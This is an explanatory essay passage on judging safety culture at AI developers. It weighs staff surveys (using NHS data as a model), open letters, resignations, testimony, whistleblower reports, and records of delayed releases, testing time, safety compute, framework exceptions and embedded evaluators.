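England's National Health Service is a good example because it publishes its results. According to *We are not getting safer* (2024), a report on patient safety, 707,460 of its 1.4 million employees answered the 2023 staff survey. The report pointed out discrepancies in the answers on patient safety and speaking up, both at ambulance services and between ethnic groups, that an average for the whole service would have hidden. It called on the NHS to address them.

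The charity Patient Safety Learning found that the share of NHS staff who would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice had stayed just above 70% for five years. This is good evidence against a claim that speaking up had become much easier. In the same survey, 38.71% of respondents did not agree that they receive feedback about changes made after errors and near misses. People may stop reporting problems if they never hear what happened to their reports.

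An AI developer could use results like these in the same way. Suppose only 40% of its 100 safety testers feel able to object to a release, compared with 80% of its other 1,900 staff. The company-wide figure would still be 78%, which looks healthy. The testers' score would give the board a reason to talk to them in private.

The survey would probably be more useful if it asked about events as well as feelings. Staff who are asked "Do you feel that management values safety?" may answer out of loyalty. The company could also ask "In the past three months, did anyone shorten a test you were running to meet a launch date?" and compare the answers with its records. A manager can't dismiss 30 reports of shortened tests as low morale, although staff may still lie or forget.

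The testers probably also know whether anyone acted on their last warning. A developer could ask everyone who raised a concern during the year whether they got a reply, whether it explained the decision, and whether they would raise a concern again. This group may be small, but it has direct experience of the system that staff should know about under the EU code.

### Letters, resignations and testimony

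People outside a developer can't see its internal surveys, so they often rely on what staff do in public. Public protest is more convincing than a survey answer because employees risk more by protesting. But the few who protest may not be typical of their colleagues.

Open letters such as *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, are one kind of evidence, but a count of signatures doesn't show what the employees who didn't sign think. If 200 of a developer's 2,000 employees sign a letter, the other 1,800 may disagree with it, dislike its wording, fear the consequences of signing or never have seen it. A letter about the pace of the whole industry is also weak evidence about any one company, because an engineer may want every developer to slow down and still think their own employer handles safety well.

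Fear affects who signs open letters. Of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter calling for a right to warn the public, four worked at OpenAI at the time, and all four signed anonymously. Signing became less risky on at least one subject in September 2026, when the heads of several developers called for slower progress themselves. If more employees sign letters calling for a slowdown now than would have in July, that may be only because they feel safer agreeing with their boss.

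A letter signed by nearly everyone can be hard to interpret too. OpenAI's employees may have signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman out of trust, self-interest or pressure from colleagues.

People sacrifice more by resigning than by signing a statement, so someone who gives up a well-paid job and explains why probably means it. But to judge whether a company has an unusual problem, outsiders need to know how many people normally leave. The resignation of 10 out of 50 safety researchers in a year (20%) would be alarming if 5% of the company's other researchers had left, but not if 20% had.

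Looking only at public resignations could make a company seem better or worse than it is. Not everyone who wants to resign in protest is able to. In the United States, a foreign researcher on a common type of work visa usually has only 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor or change their immigration status. Others stay because they think they can do more good inside the company, and many who leave say nothing in public.

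Public testimony can reveal details that a survey would miss. In September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of the company's engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models. An investigator with access to OpenAI's systems could check this claim. But all four witnesses at that hearing had left the companies or the board they described. Senators choose whom to invite, and an employee who thinks a company is careful enough makes a less interesting witness. Courts can compel reluctant people to answer, as in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but lawyers ask about the dispute, not everything a safety researcher would want to know.

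Whistleblower reports may contain the most serious information, but they are usually less public than other sources. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of reports from staff at frontier developers. The number of reports will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean only that employees trust the system more. The summary will also miss dangers that employees didn't think were serious enough to report or that they resolved with a manager.

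Public protest over-represents people with strong objections, while an internal survey may under-represent them because they are afraid to speak up or have left. Comparing the two can be useful. If 95% of a company's staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, but three members of one testing team have resigned because managers ignored their warnings, the board should look at that team's answers separately and speak to the three who left.

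### Records of what developers do

Outsiders would learn more about safety decisions from records of those decisions than from safety culture surveys. The table lists five kinds of evidence a developer could provide.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | How a company could distort it | What developers have made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of delayed and overruled releases | Whether executives accept advice to wait | Give advice orally, or set no official launch date | Individual cases, such as GPT-6.1 Astra |
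| Time allowed for tests | Whether deadlines squeeze testing | Test an early version, then change the model | Dates of some tests, such as those by GPT-4o's outside testers |
| Staff and computing for safety | What the company gives up for safety | Relabel other work as safety | Some promises and estimates |
| Exceptions to the framework | Whether the rules hold when they are inconvenient | Change the rule first, so there is no exception | Some breaches, at Anthropic |
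| Embedded outside evaluators | How staff and executives handle a bad result | Choose friendly evaluators or limit their access | Some outside test results, but little on how decisions were made |

**Delays and overruled advice.** A log of advisers' recommendations would have to include the ones executives accepted as well as the ones they rejected. Suppose advisers at one company recommend 20 delays and executives reject two, while advisers at another recommend two delays and executives accept both. The second company has no rejections, but its advisers may have learned not to recommend delays. Executives could also reduce the number of recorded rejections by discussing a release with advisers before anyone writes down a recommendation.

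The EU code could give regulators some of this information, possibly including who decided to release a model and why. Before releasing one of the most advanced models, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risks, describes how the company decided to go ahead, and explains whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The company must also record its key safety decisions and share those records with the AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The company can remove sensitive commercial information from that summary.

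The code suggests that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and testing methods. GPT-4o's main safety tests reportedly took about a week, though OpenAI released that model more than a year before the code existed. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some people testing OpenAI's newer models had only days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, so the number of days isn't enough to judge whether testing was adequate. It would help to know which planned tests staff didn't finish and how much the model changed after testing began.

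In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team responsible never received that much and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. The promised amount was also fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power later grew tenfold, it would be only 2% of the new total.

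Developers could publish the resources their safety teams requested as well as those they received. This would be harder to distort than a single total, because an executive who called product testing "safety" would still have to explain why the safety testers didn't get the computers they requested. The code requires companies to tell the AI Office what resources they gave their evaluation teams. If requests were published, a team could exaggerate them, so someone would also need to judge whether they were reasonable.

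Anthropic has published some of its failures to follow its own safety framework. In 2024, it disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that other evaluations might have left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It concluded that the failures posed minimal risk. A company that records short delays is more likely to notice long ones. The possible omission of techniques is more serious, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

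A company can avoid needing an exception to a rule by weakening the rule. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, for example, going ahead without the old protections no longer broke its policy. A public list of exceptions should therefore also include every requirement the company has weakened, with the date and the model it was developing at the time. The code requires signatories to record how and why they change their frameworks, and those records would supply part of this history.

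Outside evaluators often get access to a finished model for a few weeks. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company for months, with access to unreleased models, internal messages and meetings. They could see whether a tester's warning reached the chief executive and how its wording changed on the way, which neither a survey nor a log written by managers can show.

The US nuclear regulator has based inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It normally moves them within seven years, partly to keep them from becoming too close to the people they inspect. Evaluators at an AI developer could have the same problem, especially if the company chose and paid them or they hoped to work there later. Under the EU code, an independent evaluator can't depend financially on the developer, so a contractor who earns most of their income from that developer might not qualify.

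Companies could also hold the important discussion elsewhere, or give evaluators access to the model but not to the meeting. Even full access would be of limited use to the public if the company controlled what evaluators could publish. Stelling and colleagues checked the twelve frameworks for a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and all twelve scored zero.
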